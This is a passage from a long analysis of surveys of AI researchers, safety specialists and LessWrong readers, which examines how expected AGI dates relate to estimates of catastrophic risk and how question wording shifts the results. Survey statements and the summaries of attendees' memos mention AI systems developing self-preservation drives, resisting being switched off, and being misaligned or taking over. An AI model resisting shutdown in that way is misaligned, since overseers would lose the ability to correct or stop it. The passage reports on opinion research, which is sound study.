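At least 15 people accepted the alignment argument while putting AGI 50 or more years away. In the wide-range group, 11 of the 19 people who answered (58%) accepted the argument. That leaves 53 people who expected AGI without giving a wide range, 35 of whom accepted it. Of those 53, 19 put AGI under 50 years away and one gave no horizon. Even if all 20 accepted the argument, that leaves 15 of the 35 who put AGI 50 or more years away.

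Fewer people expected AGI within 50 years but did not accept the argument. The analysts found that acceptance was higher among people who expected AGI within 50 years than in the wide-range group, so at most seven of the 19 can have rejected the argument. If accepting the argument counts as a high risk estimate, there were at least 15 long-timeline pessimists and at most seven short-timeline optimists.

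That result depends heavily on where both lines are drawn. Calling an argument valid once during an hour's conversation is a much lower bar than giving a 10% chance of extinction, so a count based on risk estimates could easily reverse it. Still, some interviewees who thought AGI was far away took the arguments seriously. Of the eight who worked on interpretability (finding out how AI models work internally), none fell in the under-50 group, but six accepted the alignment argument.

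Part of the link between expecting AGI and accepting the arguments may come from where people worked. Interviewees at higher-ranked universities were more likely to expect AGI (a correlation of 0.27) and to accept both arguments (0.37). This pattern alone could link the two answers, as could the regional differences in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The analysts tested many correlations without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these could be due to chance.

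### How reliable the tags are

One person who had not conducted the interviews did most of the tagging by hand, with some help and corrections from the interviewer. The taggers could see the rest of the conversation, and nobody systematically checked their work. A tagger who has just read someone dismiss AGI may be more likely to read that person's vague reply about alignment as a rejection, which would strengthen the apparent link between the two answers.

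The rule for counting people who contradicted themselves matters even more. The analysts counted anyone who ever called the alignment argument valid as accepting it, which gives 55 of 95 people (58%). But 58 people called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 said both. If the analysts had instead counted anyone who ever called it invalid as rejecting it, the number accepting it would have been at most 37 (39%).

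Gates also did not ask everyone every question, sometimes skipping one because the person seemed uninterested or frustrated. This has little effect on the comparison of dates and arguments, since at least 91 people answered each of those questions. It has a large effect on the results for whether people would work on alignment research. Only 55 people answered that question, and Gates tended not to ask it of people who thought AGI would never come or that the arguments were wrong.

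The interviews may also have changed the interviewees' views. When Gates emailed 86 of them five or six months later, 42 of the 82 who replied said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

### Field's survey

Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, and about 100 were PhD students. The safety researchers came mainly from the ERA:AI Fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the work. About two thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

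Some of the groups are very small. The published percentages for each career group exactly fit 86 answers: 57 academics, 14 people in industry, eight safety researchers and seven others. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people. These counts are calculated from the percentages and averages.

Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field wrote the statements after using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's interviews. The two studies therefore overlap in content, and a reason that seldom came up with Gates had little chance of becoming a statement. These seven bear most directly on risk and dates:

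| Statement | Agree | Safety (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
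| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Apart from the general statement that the risks are overstated, safety researchers and academics differed most on whether people could switch an AI off, with a gap of 1.64 points. The gap on whether AGI is too far away to worry about was 1.32 points. The two groups were much closer on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, a claim close to Gates's shutdown argument. Academics who agree that an AI may want to stay on, but expect to be able to switch it off, would have a reason for low concern that doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

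The industry responses also suggest that expecting AGI to be far away does not fully explain why some experts think the risks are overstated. Industry respondents agreed slightly less than academics that AGI is too far away to worry about, but slightly more that the risks are overstated. Both differences are 0.3 points or less, though, and each industry average has a margin of error of roughly ±0.6 points because the group had about 14 people.

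### The two camps

Field describes two clusters of belief. People with the "AI as a controllable tool" view tend to think that AI will have no goals of its own, that people can turn it off and that the risks are overstated. People with the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" view expect self-preservation drives and want researchers to prioritise safety. The clusters are based on correlations of at least 0.25 between beliefs, and Field does not count how many people hold each view. When two beliefs have a correlation of 0.25, about 42% of people are above the median on one and below it on the other, so many respondents probably hold a mixture of the two views.

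Field reports agreement with statements and gives no estimates of catastrophe, although *p(doom)* appears in the paper's title. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) nevertheless describes the tool camp as having a low p(doom) and the agent camp as having a high one. That may well be true on average, but the researcher with a 0.25% risk estimate in the earlier example could agree with every belief in the agent camp.

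Timelines cause a similar confusion. Field found that people with the tool view preferred "shorter AGI timelines", but the question was when people *should* build AGI, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible". The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Someone who wants AGI as fast as possible and thinks the risks are overstated might look like a short-timeline optimist but not expect it until 2090.

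The survey came closest to asking for an expected date with the statement that AGI is too far away to worry about, but responses to it depend on attitudes as well as forecasts. Two people who both expect AGI in 2060 could respond differently because only one thinks a problem 35 years away deserves attention now. A long-timeline pessimist would probably disagree with the statement and so look like someone who expects AGI soon.

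Respondents who agreed with the statement did not necessarily dismiss the danger from AI. While 42% agreed with it, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% agreed with both (42 + 77 − 100) if the same people rated each statement. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that do not require AGI, such as one respondent's example of autonomous weapons leading to more military confrontation.

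### Whether unfamiliarity explains low concern

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents familiar with it, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it.

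The direction of this link is unclear, since people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about how to control it. The link is also fairly weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that the risks are overstated, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Part of the correlation probably comes from safety researchers, who know the terms because of their jobs.

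The same survey included a more direct test of whether unfamiliarity explains low concern. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on alignment, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. If unfamiliarity were the main reason, the warnings should have had a clearer effect, though a passage that takes less than five minutes to read can't replace knowledge of a whole field.

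## Surveys of AI safety leaders and LessWrong readers

Few of the researchers whom Gates and Field reached specialise in AI safety. The Summit on Existential Security, a small conference run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, gathers AI safety specialists and others who work on threats to humanity's survival. In February 2026, before that year's summit, the organisers asked attendees to estimate the risk and say when they expected AGI. They published the correlation between the two answers, which nobody appears to have done for AI Impacts' surveys or the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

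### The 2026 summit survey

The results cover the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers. The organisers defined AGI as one or more AI systems that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing the work better and more cheaply than humans, whether or not employers adopt them. The risk estimate is each respondent's probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100".

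| | Median | Middle half | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of AGI | 2033 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |
| Chance of extinction or disempowerment | 25% | 14–50% | 5–95% |

The correlation between the two answers is −0.25, so respondents who expect AGI sooner tend to give slightly higher risks. If the answers follow a bell curve, the arcsine formula for a median split implies that 42% of respondents, or about 25 of the 59, are either short-timeline optimists or long-timeline pessimists, with roughly 12 in each group. The organisers did not report an actual count.

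They also depend on a small sample. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.48 to 0.01, which barely includes zero. Over that range, the formula puts 34% to 50% of people off the diagonal.

With a correlation this weak, an attendee's date is little help in predicting their risk estimate. The risk estimates have a standard deviation of 24.2 percentage points, and a linear prediction from the dates would still have a typical error of about 23.4 points.

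The slope of that line is not trivial, though. If the dates followed a bell curve, a middle half spanning five years would imply a standard deviation of about 3.7 years. Expecting AGI a year sooner would then go with about 1.6 extra points of risk, compared with one point a year in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* The comparison is loose because that paper's model describes one person's view, while the survey compares different people. The slope's interval is also wide, from about zero to three points.

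The risk estimates range from 5% to 95%, a nineteenfold difference. Every respondent's median year falls in this century, which implies at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2100, so disagreement about that chance can explain at most a factor of two. Most of the rest must come from views about how dangerous AGI would be, or from other threats. The organisers did not limit the question to AI, and one respondent said that most of their probability came from the side effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

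### Nobody at the summit was late

Under the fixed cut-offs, none of the 59 people can be a long-timeline pessimist. The survey took place in February 2026, so a date counts as early if it falls by early 2046, and the latest median year anyone gave was 2045. The median split counts a dozen people as long-timeline pessimists because their dates are late compared with others at the summit, but someone in that group might expect AGI in 2036 and give a 40% risk.

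Short-timeline optimists are then the people who gave a risk below 10%, whatever the correlation. The lowest answer was 5%, and a quarter of respondents gave 14% or less, so there were between one and about 15 of them. The count would probably be slightly higher for AI risk alone, since someone who gave 12% for all threats combined might attribute only 8% to AI.

The wording also kept some people out of the optimist group. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. If the question had asked only about extinction, this person would have counted as a short-timeline optimist.

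A median year also leaves out much of what a person believes. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's own forecast for superintelligence gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2027 but did not reach 90% until 2195. Summit attendees may have similarly wide ranges, and someone with an early median can still take a late arrival seriously.

### Disagreement about funding

Attendees with earlier and later dates differed more clearly on how to allocate resources. The organisers asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into each type of threat, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The average for takeover by misaligned AI was −0.14, a slight preference for fewer resources. Respondents with median years up to 2032 leaned towards more, while those with later median years leaned substantially towards fewer.

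One possible reason is that people who expect AGI by 2032 think the field has only a few years to solve alignment. People who expect it later may think ordinary research will make enough progress, and worry more about what someone could do with an AI that obeys them. The most popular cause was preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. It averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for it.

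The later group's answers do not imply low risk estimates. One respondent wrote that all the problems deserved much more support and that their scores reflected which ones seemed most neglected. A critic of the survey pointed out that respondents who imagined dividing a fixed budget had to give some threats a negative score to be consistent. A long-timeline pessimist with a 60% risk estimate could therefore vote to move money away from misaligned AI.

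Attendees' memos for the event suggest a reason for disagreement about risk other than timelines. Some attendees thought that alignment might be solvable and that developers had largely dealt with worrying behaviour in recent models. Others thought that current models were already misaligned in ways that would threaten humanity's survival if the models were more capable.

### The dispute over who was invited

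One critic objected to the survey's description of its respondents as "leaders and key thinkers" in AI safety. The critic argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas common in effective altruism circles, and had then given them memos by prominent members of that community. If so, the attendees' agreement would mostly amplify existing voices. The critic guessed that the invited group represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

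Another commenter listed five schools of thought about AI risk that differ from this group's, including academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI development. An attendee replied that about half of them had decent representation at the summit.

The organiser accepted that an event about existential risk selects people who care about it, but thought the critic had overstated the influence of the memos. Soon after the memo platform opened, the organisers began ranking memos by attendees' votes, and some they had highlighted got fewer votes than others. The organiser also thought it likely that many people answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, but did not have complete data to confirm this. The organiser believed the results showed a wide range of opinion.

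The critic's complaint about memos matters mainly for the funding answers, since the memos in question promoted work on AI-enabled takeovers. The choice of invitees matters more for the answers about AGI dates and risk. As a third commenter noted, people who think AGI is very far away have less reason to make AI safety their career. People who worry about the present harms of AI often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend. The organisers acknowledged that requiring respondents to agree to publication also filtered the sample.

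### How joining a community changes the counts

This kind of selection can change the number of short-timeline optimists and long-timeline pessimists in a survey even if nobody's views change. Imagine 400 people, with 100 in each combination of short or long timelines and low or high risk estimates. Timelines and risk estimates are unrelated in this group, and half of the people are short-timeline optimists or long-timeline pessimists. Now suppose that only some of them join a community, and a survey covers only the community's members.

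| Who joins | Members | Short-timeline optimists | Long-timeline pessimists | Share off the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 400 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| All but the late and low-risk | 300 | 100 | 100 | 67% |
| Only the high-risk | 200 | 0 | 100 | 50% |
| Only the early | 200 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Only the early and high-risk | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

In the second row, people join if they have an early date, a high risk estimate, or both, since either is a reason to think AI is urgent. Only people with late dates and low risk estimates stay away. They were on the expected diagonal, so two thirds of the remaining members are off it.

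This also creates a correlation in the unexpected direction. Every member with a late date expects high risk, because people with late dates who expected low risk never joined, while only half of the members with early dates do. If early dates and low risk are coded as 0, and late dates and high risk as 1, the correlation between late dates and high risk is 0.5 among members, even though it was zero among the original 400. Anyone who surveyed only the members could wrongly conclude that expecting AGI later makes people more worried.

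In the third row, half of the members are long-timeline pessimists and none are short-timeline optimists. We would expect this pattern in a community that people join because they fear AI, and its lack of optimists would not be evidence that they are rare elsewhere.

Under the fixed cut-offs, the summit looks most like a mixture of the last two rows. Everyone falls in the early group, and at least three quarters fall in the high-risk group. People with late dates or low risk estimates had fewer reasons to attend, which partly explains the absence of long-timeline pessimists.

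The link between timelines and risk estimates could also be stronger than it looks, because the range of dates is narrow. If a wider group had dates spread twice as far apart, with the same slope and the same scatter of risk estimates around it, the correlation would be about −0.46 instead of −0.25. After a median split, the combined share of short-timeline optimists and long-timeline pessimists would fall from 42% to 35%. Nobody knows whether the same slope would hold among people who expect AGI in 2060 or 2100.

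Risk estimates also depend on who answers. Rob Bensinger's *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021) reports 44 replies to a survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Another team surveyed 75 people from an overlapping set of organisations in the same period and got a median of 10% for existential catastrophe due to AI, even though its question also covered misuse.

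Part of the difference may be due to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism, where Bensinger worked. Among respondents who named an employer, 5 of 27 in his survey came from MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the other. The MIRI respondents' mean was 80%. Leaving them out, along with everyone who named no employer, lowers his survey's mean from about 40% to 28%, still above the other survey's 23%, so differences in the questions probably also mattered.

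Neither team asked for an AGI date, but some answers bear on timing. One of Bensinger's respondents gave humanity a 94% chance of achieving AGI and put the risk at about 2%, so doubts about AGI do not explain the low estimate. This person may have been a short-timeline optimist, but their expected date for AGI is unknown. In the other survey, the median risk was 5% within 50 years and 10% at any time. Someone who held both median views would place half of the risk after about 2071, well beyond the date by which every summit respondent in 2026 expected AGI to be more likely than not.

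In 2024, the company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, recruited mostly through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they predicted that most of their colleagues did. The anonymised answers are public, although respondents rated their agreement with statements instead of giving a year for AGI and a probability of catastrophe.

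### LessWrong's reader surveys

LessWrong's readers are a less selective group than the summit's guests. Anyone who reads the site can take its reader survey, which a volunteer runs and its organisers have called unofficial. In the 2024 round, 24% of respondents considered themselves members of the AI alignment community, 47% did not, and the rest said "sorta".

For the date question, readers say when they expect the Singularity, a point at which technological progress becomes too fast for people to follow. For the risk question, they estimate the probability that a catastrophe from any cause will kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 round had a probability question about catastrophe from AI specifically.

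| | 2023 round | 2024 round |
|---|---|---|
| People who took part | 558 | 279 |
| Singularity, median year | 2040 | 2040 |
| Singularity, middle half | 2033–2060 | 2032–2060 |
| Catastrophe question, median answer | 65% | 30% |
| Catastrophe question, middle half | 30–80% | 10–65% |

The median answer to the catastrophe question fell from 65% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, probably because of an error in the 2023 form. The form's heading named the risk of a global catastrophe, but the question beneath it asked for the probability that humanity would reach 2100 without one. If everyone answered the question, the 2023 median implies a 35% risk, close to the 2024 figure. Some people may have answered the heading instead, and there is no way to tell which ones.

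The organiser corrected this in 2024 by asking for the probability that humanity would "NOT make it to 2100 without any catastrophe" of that size. One reader asked for a version without the double negative. A short-timeline optimist who misread the question and entered 95% instead of 5% would appear to be a pessimist.

The typical risk estimate in the 2024 answers is similar to the summit's, at 30% compared with 25%, but the middle half of the dates spans 28 years instead of five. Some of the wider spread is due to the milestone, since people may expect the Singularity well after AGI. With this spread, some readers count as late under the fixed cut-offs.

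The published quartiles for December 2024 imply that long-timeline pessimists were at least as numerous as short-timeline optimists. Dates up to 2044 counted as early. The median was 2040 and a quarter of respondents gave 2060 or later, so between 50% and 75% were early. A quarter gave a risk of 10% or less, so at least 75% were high-risk.

As with AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the long-timeline pessimists' lead over the short-timeline optimists equals the share of readers who see high risk minus the share who expect early dates. This difference is at least zero, so there are at least as many pessimists as optimists. If readers' dates and risk estimates are unrelated and 75% see high risk, pessimists make up 19% to 38% of readers and optimists 13% to 19%. Among machine-learning researchers in 2023, optimists led by 12 points with the same 10% risk threshold and dates split at the median.

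This calculation assumes that similar people answered each question, which may not be true. Readers who do not expect a Singularity can leave the date blank, and at least 35 of the 236 people who gave a risk estimate in 2024 gave no date. Any of them who see a high risk of catastrophe but expect no Singularity are close to being long-timeline pessimists and are missing from the date figures.

The balance also depends on the milestone. In 2023, the same readers estimated the year by which AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks that expert humans do. The median was 2030, and three quarters of respondents gave 2035 or earlier. If 2035 is the cutoff for short timelines, at most 25% of them could be long-timeline pessimists.

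In five consecutive rounds of the LessWrong survey up to 2016, a quarter of respondents put the Singularity at 2150 or later. By 2022, more than half gave dates earlier than the first quartile in 2016. Over the same period, participation fell from 3,083 people to 186, so the survey can't show how much of the shift came from readers changing their minds and how much from readers leaving. People with late dates and little worry may have been the most likely to lose interest as the site's discussions turned to AI.

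### The unused paired answers

Neither results post gives a correlation between the Singularity date and the risk of catastrophe, but anyone could calculate one from the individual answers, which the organiser released in both rounds for respondents who agreed to it. LessWrong's *Surveys* index includes an analysis of the 2023 data that found only a weak link between people's estimates that cryonics will work and their interest in signing up for it. The same method would work for dates and risk.

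The 2024 data would be a better choice than the 2023 data, whose risk answers are ambiguous. After the organiser removed implausible years, 193 dates remained, so a correlation would have a margin of error of at least ±0.14. As with AI Impacts' data, an analyst should rank the dates before correlating them, because a few extreme answers pulled the original 2024 mean to the year 2677.

A newer round could add more pairs. According to *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2025), the organiser copied the 2024 questions and changed some, including a couple of the probability questions. The survey closed in January 2026, but LessWrong's index listed no results as of June 2026.

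Until someone does the analysis, the published medians are a poor substitute for paired answers. In *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, a set of polls on the Effective Altruism Forum, voters chose a year for AGI and a year by which the world would "get crazy". The medians suggested that voters expected the craziness about one year after AGI, but matching each voter's two answers gave a gap of about three years. The poll's organiser also suspected that people who work on AI were more likely to vote, the same kind of selection that shaped the summit's answers.

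## How definitions, anchoring and unstable answers shift the counts

Counts of short-timeline optimists and long-timeline pessimists rely on the dates and risk estimates that respondents give, so differences in wording can put someone in a different group even if their views stay the same. In an AI Impacts experiment, changing the definition of the milestone moved the combined forecast by almost 70 years. In a Forecasting Research Institute experiment, changing how researchers asked about extinction lowered the typical estimate by a factor of about 600,000.

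### Definitions of AGI

In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to forecast either HLMI, which covers every task, or the full automation of labour (FAOL), which requires machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116.

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI, but the forecasts put it 69 years later. Grace and colleagues also found gaps of more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds.

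The paper does not establish why the FAOL dates are later than the HLMI dates, but it suggests several possible reasons. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the FAOL dates may allow for wars or collapses. People who forecast FAOL had also just given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. They may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Or they may have given the date when employers would adopt the machines, although the question asked only about feasibility.

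Other answers in the survey count against the explanation about physical work. Respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers) or science (77) as among the last to be automated. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to wire a new house within 17 years. Thinking about hard cases is a more plausible explanation, but everyone who forecast FAOL answered the occupation questions first, so the survey cannot isolate its effect.

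The choice of milestone can determine whether short-timeline optimists or long-timeline pessimists are the larger group. The fixed cut-offs count dates up to 2043 as early in this survey, and between a third and two thirds of the people who forecast HLMI gave early dates. Adamczewski published enough of the raw FAOL answers to do the same calculation. Among people who gave years, between 15% and 50% expected a 50% chance of FAOL within 20 years. Among people who gave probabilities, at most about 15% thought FAOL was at least 50% likely within 20 years. Averaging the two groups gives an early share for FAOL of between about 7% and 33%.

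Long-timeline pessimists' lead over short-timeline optimists equals the 38% who were high-risk at the 10% line minus the early share. AI Impacts assigned the milestones at random, so the 38% should be about right for both. With FAOL as the milestone, pessimists outnumber optimists by at least 5 percentage points, however dates and risk are related. With HLMI, the result could be anything from a 5-point lead for pessimists to a 29-point lead for optimists. These are calculations from published totals, and nobody has counted the groups directly.

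Articles that give a date from the survey usually give only the earlier one. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. He recommends combining the answers into a single forecast, which has a median of 2073. That may be a fair headline figure, but it would work poorly for dividing individuals into early and late groups, since most people who forecast HLMI would count as early and most who forecast FAOL would count as late.

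Other surveys use different tests. One question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, so participants had to forecast his standards as well as the technology. Superforecasters gave this about a 20% chance by 2050. They gave the tournament's "advanced AI" a 50% chance by 2060, but gave the more demanding AGI of the postmortem survey only a 13% chance by 2070. Fewer of them answered the "advanced AI" question.

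The 2026 summit survey's test, automating more than 90% of 2025 job roles, can be met while AI still can't do some jobs, but HLMI and FAOL allow no exceptions. Suppose someone in 2026 expects AI to be able to do 90% of roles by 2035, Bostrom to accept that AGI exists in 2040, and the last few occupations, such as surgery and childcare, to remain beyond AI until 2060. If a date counts as early in a 2026 survey when it falls by 2046, the first two dates are early and the third is not.

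| Test | Date given | Group if risk estimate is 5% | Group if risk estimate is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of 2025 job roles | 2035 | Short-timeline optimist | On the expected diagonal |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | 2040 | Short-timeline optimist | On the expected diagonal |
| Every occupation | 2060 | On the expected diagonal | Long-timeline pessimist |

Whether someone counts as a short-timeline optimist or a long-timeline pessimist can depend on a survey's test for advanced AI, even if their view of the future stays the same. An easier test would be met sooner, so it produces more short-timeline optimists, while a harder test produces more long-timeline pessimists.

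Respondents do not always react to the threshold, though. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers that defined the milestone as machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. The combined forecast was 2060. In 2016, when the milestone covered every task, the forecast averaged the same way was 2058. The easier target should have produced an earlier date. A general shift towards later dates between the two surveys could have cancelled the effect, but respondents may also have answered about a vague idea of human-level AI without weighing the exact threshold.

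People can also read the same definition differently. Both sides of the institute's debate on AI risk thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100, but Karger told 80,000 Hours that they may have disagreed about how large an advance in AI this would be. If the sceptics had a weaker system in mind, the two sides disagreed about risk partly because they were forecasting different things.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

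AI Impacts also randomly asked half the respondents the date question in years and the other half in probabilities within set periods. The typical respondent put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second. The 20-year line falls between these answers, so the typical respondent had a short timeline under one version and a long timeline under the other.

The same thing happens with narrower milestones. In Adamczewski's analysis of the question about retail salespeople, about 85% of the people who gave years expected machines to have at least an even chance of doing the job by 2043, but the median chance for that year among those who gave probabilities was 50%.

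Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019. People who gave years had timelines 57% shorter than people who gave probabilities. The form of the question was the only significant predictor of timelines in a statistical model that included both respondents' backgrounds and features of the survey. Respondents who had studied in Asia had timelines 49% shorter than those who had studied in North America, but only in a model that left out the form of the question and other features of the survey.

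Pooling answers to the two versions of the question and splitting them at a single median mislabels some people as early or late. In the raw HLMI answers, the median time to a 50% chance was 20 years among people who gave years and about 40 among people who gave probabilities, so the pooled median would be roughly 28. Someone who gave 25 years would then count as early despite being later than most people who got the same version, and someone whose probabilities implied 30 years would count as late despite being earlier than most people who got theirs.

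As a rough estimate from the raw answers, about one respondent in seven is wrongly classified as early or late. This assumes that the logarithms of the dates follow a bell curve with the same spread in both halves of the sample. About 64% of people who gave years would then count as early, compared with 36% of those who gave probabilities, when both figures should be 50%.

Analysts can correct for differences in question wording by ranking each respondent among people who got the same version, then using the ranks. The 2023 survey had four versions because it asked about two milestones in two forms each. Ranking within each version would let an analyst use about 2,490 dates instead of the 1,714 for HLMI alone. This method works because AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the groups should hold similar views.

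Ranking matters more for labelling individuals than for measuring the correlation. Under the same assumptions, a correlation of −0.25 within each version would become about −0.235 after pooling, and the share of people off the diagonal would hardly change. Ranking also doesn't work for the fixed cut-offs, which need an actual year. Grace and colleagues do not know which version gives more accurate forecasts, so they weight the two equally.

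### What counts as a catastrophe

The risk questions cover different outcomes. One tournament question covered extinction alone, while the summit's question and AI Impacts' direct questions also covered permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts' impact question covered anything "extremely bad".

Polls on the Effective Altruism Forum suggest this difference matters. About 80% of the 21 voters on the definition of "doom" did not count disempowerment. In separate polls with about a dozen votes or fewer, the median chance was 15% for a catastrophe with mass loss of life and 15% for disempowerment. Someone who held both median views and treated the outcomes as separate would give a 15% risk under one definition and 30% under the other. Both figures exceed the 10% line, but someone who gave each outcome a 6% chance would count as low-risk in a survey about extinction and high-risk in one that included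 disempowerment.

These polls are tiny, and the people who vote on that forum are unusually interested in AI risk. But the distinction may help explain why AI Impacts' 2023 respondents gave higher average risks on the direct questions than on the seemingly broader impact question. A respondent who thinks disempowerment could turn out well would count it when answering a direct question, which names it, but not when estimating the chance of "extremely bad" outcomes.

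On the direct question about human inability to control AI, 51% gave at least a 10% chance, compared with 38% on the impact question. Respondents answered both kinds of question, so if those who got the direct question were typical in their answers to the impact question, at least 13% of them were low-risk on the impact question and high-risk on the direct one. The true share is probably larger, since some people will have switched the other way.

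The two questions require different assumptions, so respondents can change sides between them without contradicting themselves. Still, at least about one respondent in eight belongs to a different group depending on which risk answer the analyst uses. Their dates stay the same, so each of them moves on or off the diagonal.

### Anchoring on numbers

Anchoring is the tendency to give answers close to a number one has recently seen. The Forecasting Research Institute found an example in a survey of 912 college graduates that it ran alongside the tournament. The graduates first answered in percentages, and their median chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the medians for the superforecasters and the AI experts.

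The institute then asked the same group a new version of the question. It showed them ten events with known odds, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in their life (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents had to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance. The median estimate of the chance of AI causing extinction fell from 2%, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, a 600,000-fold difference.

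The experiment showed respondents examples of rare events and also switched from percentages to odds, and either change could have lowered the answers. Percentages may encourage numbers between 1 and 99, while people mostly encounter odds in contexts such as lotteries. In a follow-up, the institute removed the rarest examples, and Karger said several people chose the lowest number still on the list. He thought they might be badly calibrated, or might only have meant that the risk was very low.

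Seeing other numbers can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked the host to guess the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting, and the host said less than one in a million. After hearing that the chance for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, the host changed the answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of roughly 1 in 50,000. This is one anecdote, but it shows why the lower answer in the extinction experiment isn't necessarily the distorted one. Extinction estimates, unlike those for stings, can't be checked against a record of past events.

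In 2024, Karger said that the institute had not yet run the test on superforecasters or AI experts. Both groups may be less sensitive to the examples, since superforecasters practise with probabilities and many experts already had an estimate. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to their respondents to some extent. They doubt that further examples would lower the answers drastically, because people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. That evidence is weak, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to think about it.

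The fixed cut-offs avoid some of this problem. The answers 2% and 1 in 30 million are both far below 10%, so most of these college graduates would count as low-risk either way. But some people may be above the line only because of the percentage format. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said on a podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction and then put the chance at about 15%. She would count as high-risk under the 10% cut-off. If many respondents use percentages as she did, some people in the high-risk groups think of themselves as optimists.

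Anchoring doesn't change a median split if it moves everyone's answer without changing their order. The follow-up suggests that this order can be lost at the low end, because everyone who chooses the lowest available number is tied.

Participants in the tournament suspected that published estimates had influenced them too. Their background material on AI risk listed seven earlier forecasts, four of them exactly 5%. One participant, who put the risk of extinction at 22%, thought that many others had treated Toby Ord's 10% and a similar estimate by Joe Carlsmith as the "doomer" position and been unwilling to go beyond it. Another guessed that about an eighth of their group had copied the structure of Carlsmith's calculation and put in their own numbers. A biology expert admitted to following everyone else on the AI questions.

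These are the recollections of a few people, and the results only partly support them. The AI experts' median of 3% was fairly close to the listed forecasts, but the superforecasters had seen the same list and their median was less than a tenth of the experts'. The published numbers may have limited how high people's answers went without raising the answers of people who were already sceptical.

A ceiling at 10% would complicate the counts because 10% is also the line between low and high risk. Rounding causes a similar problem. The medians for all of AI Impacts' extinction questions were exactly 5% or 10%, and someone who thinks the risk is about 7% but gives a round number has to choose between the two. The preprint by Grace and colleagues describes the same shares of respondents as giving "at least" 10% in one place and "greater than" 10% in another. If a tenth of respondents wrote exactly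 10%, the two descriptions would differ by ten percentage points.

### Whether the questions suggest the answers

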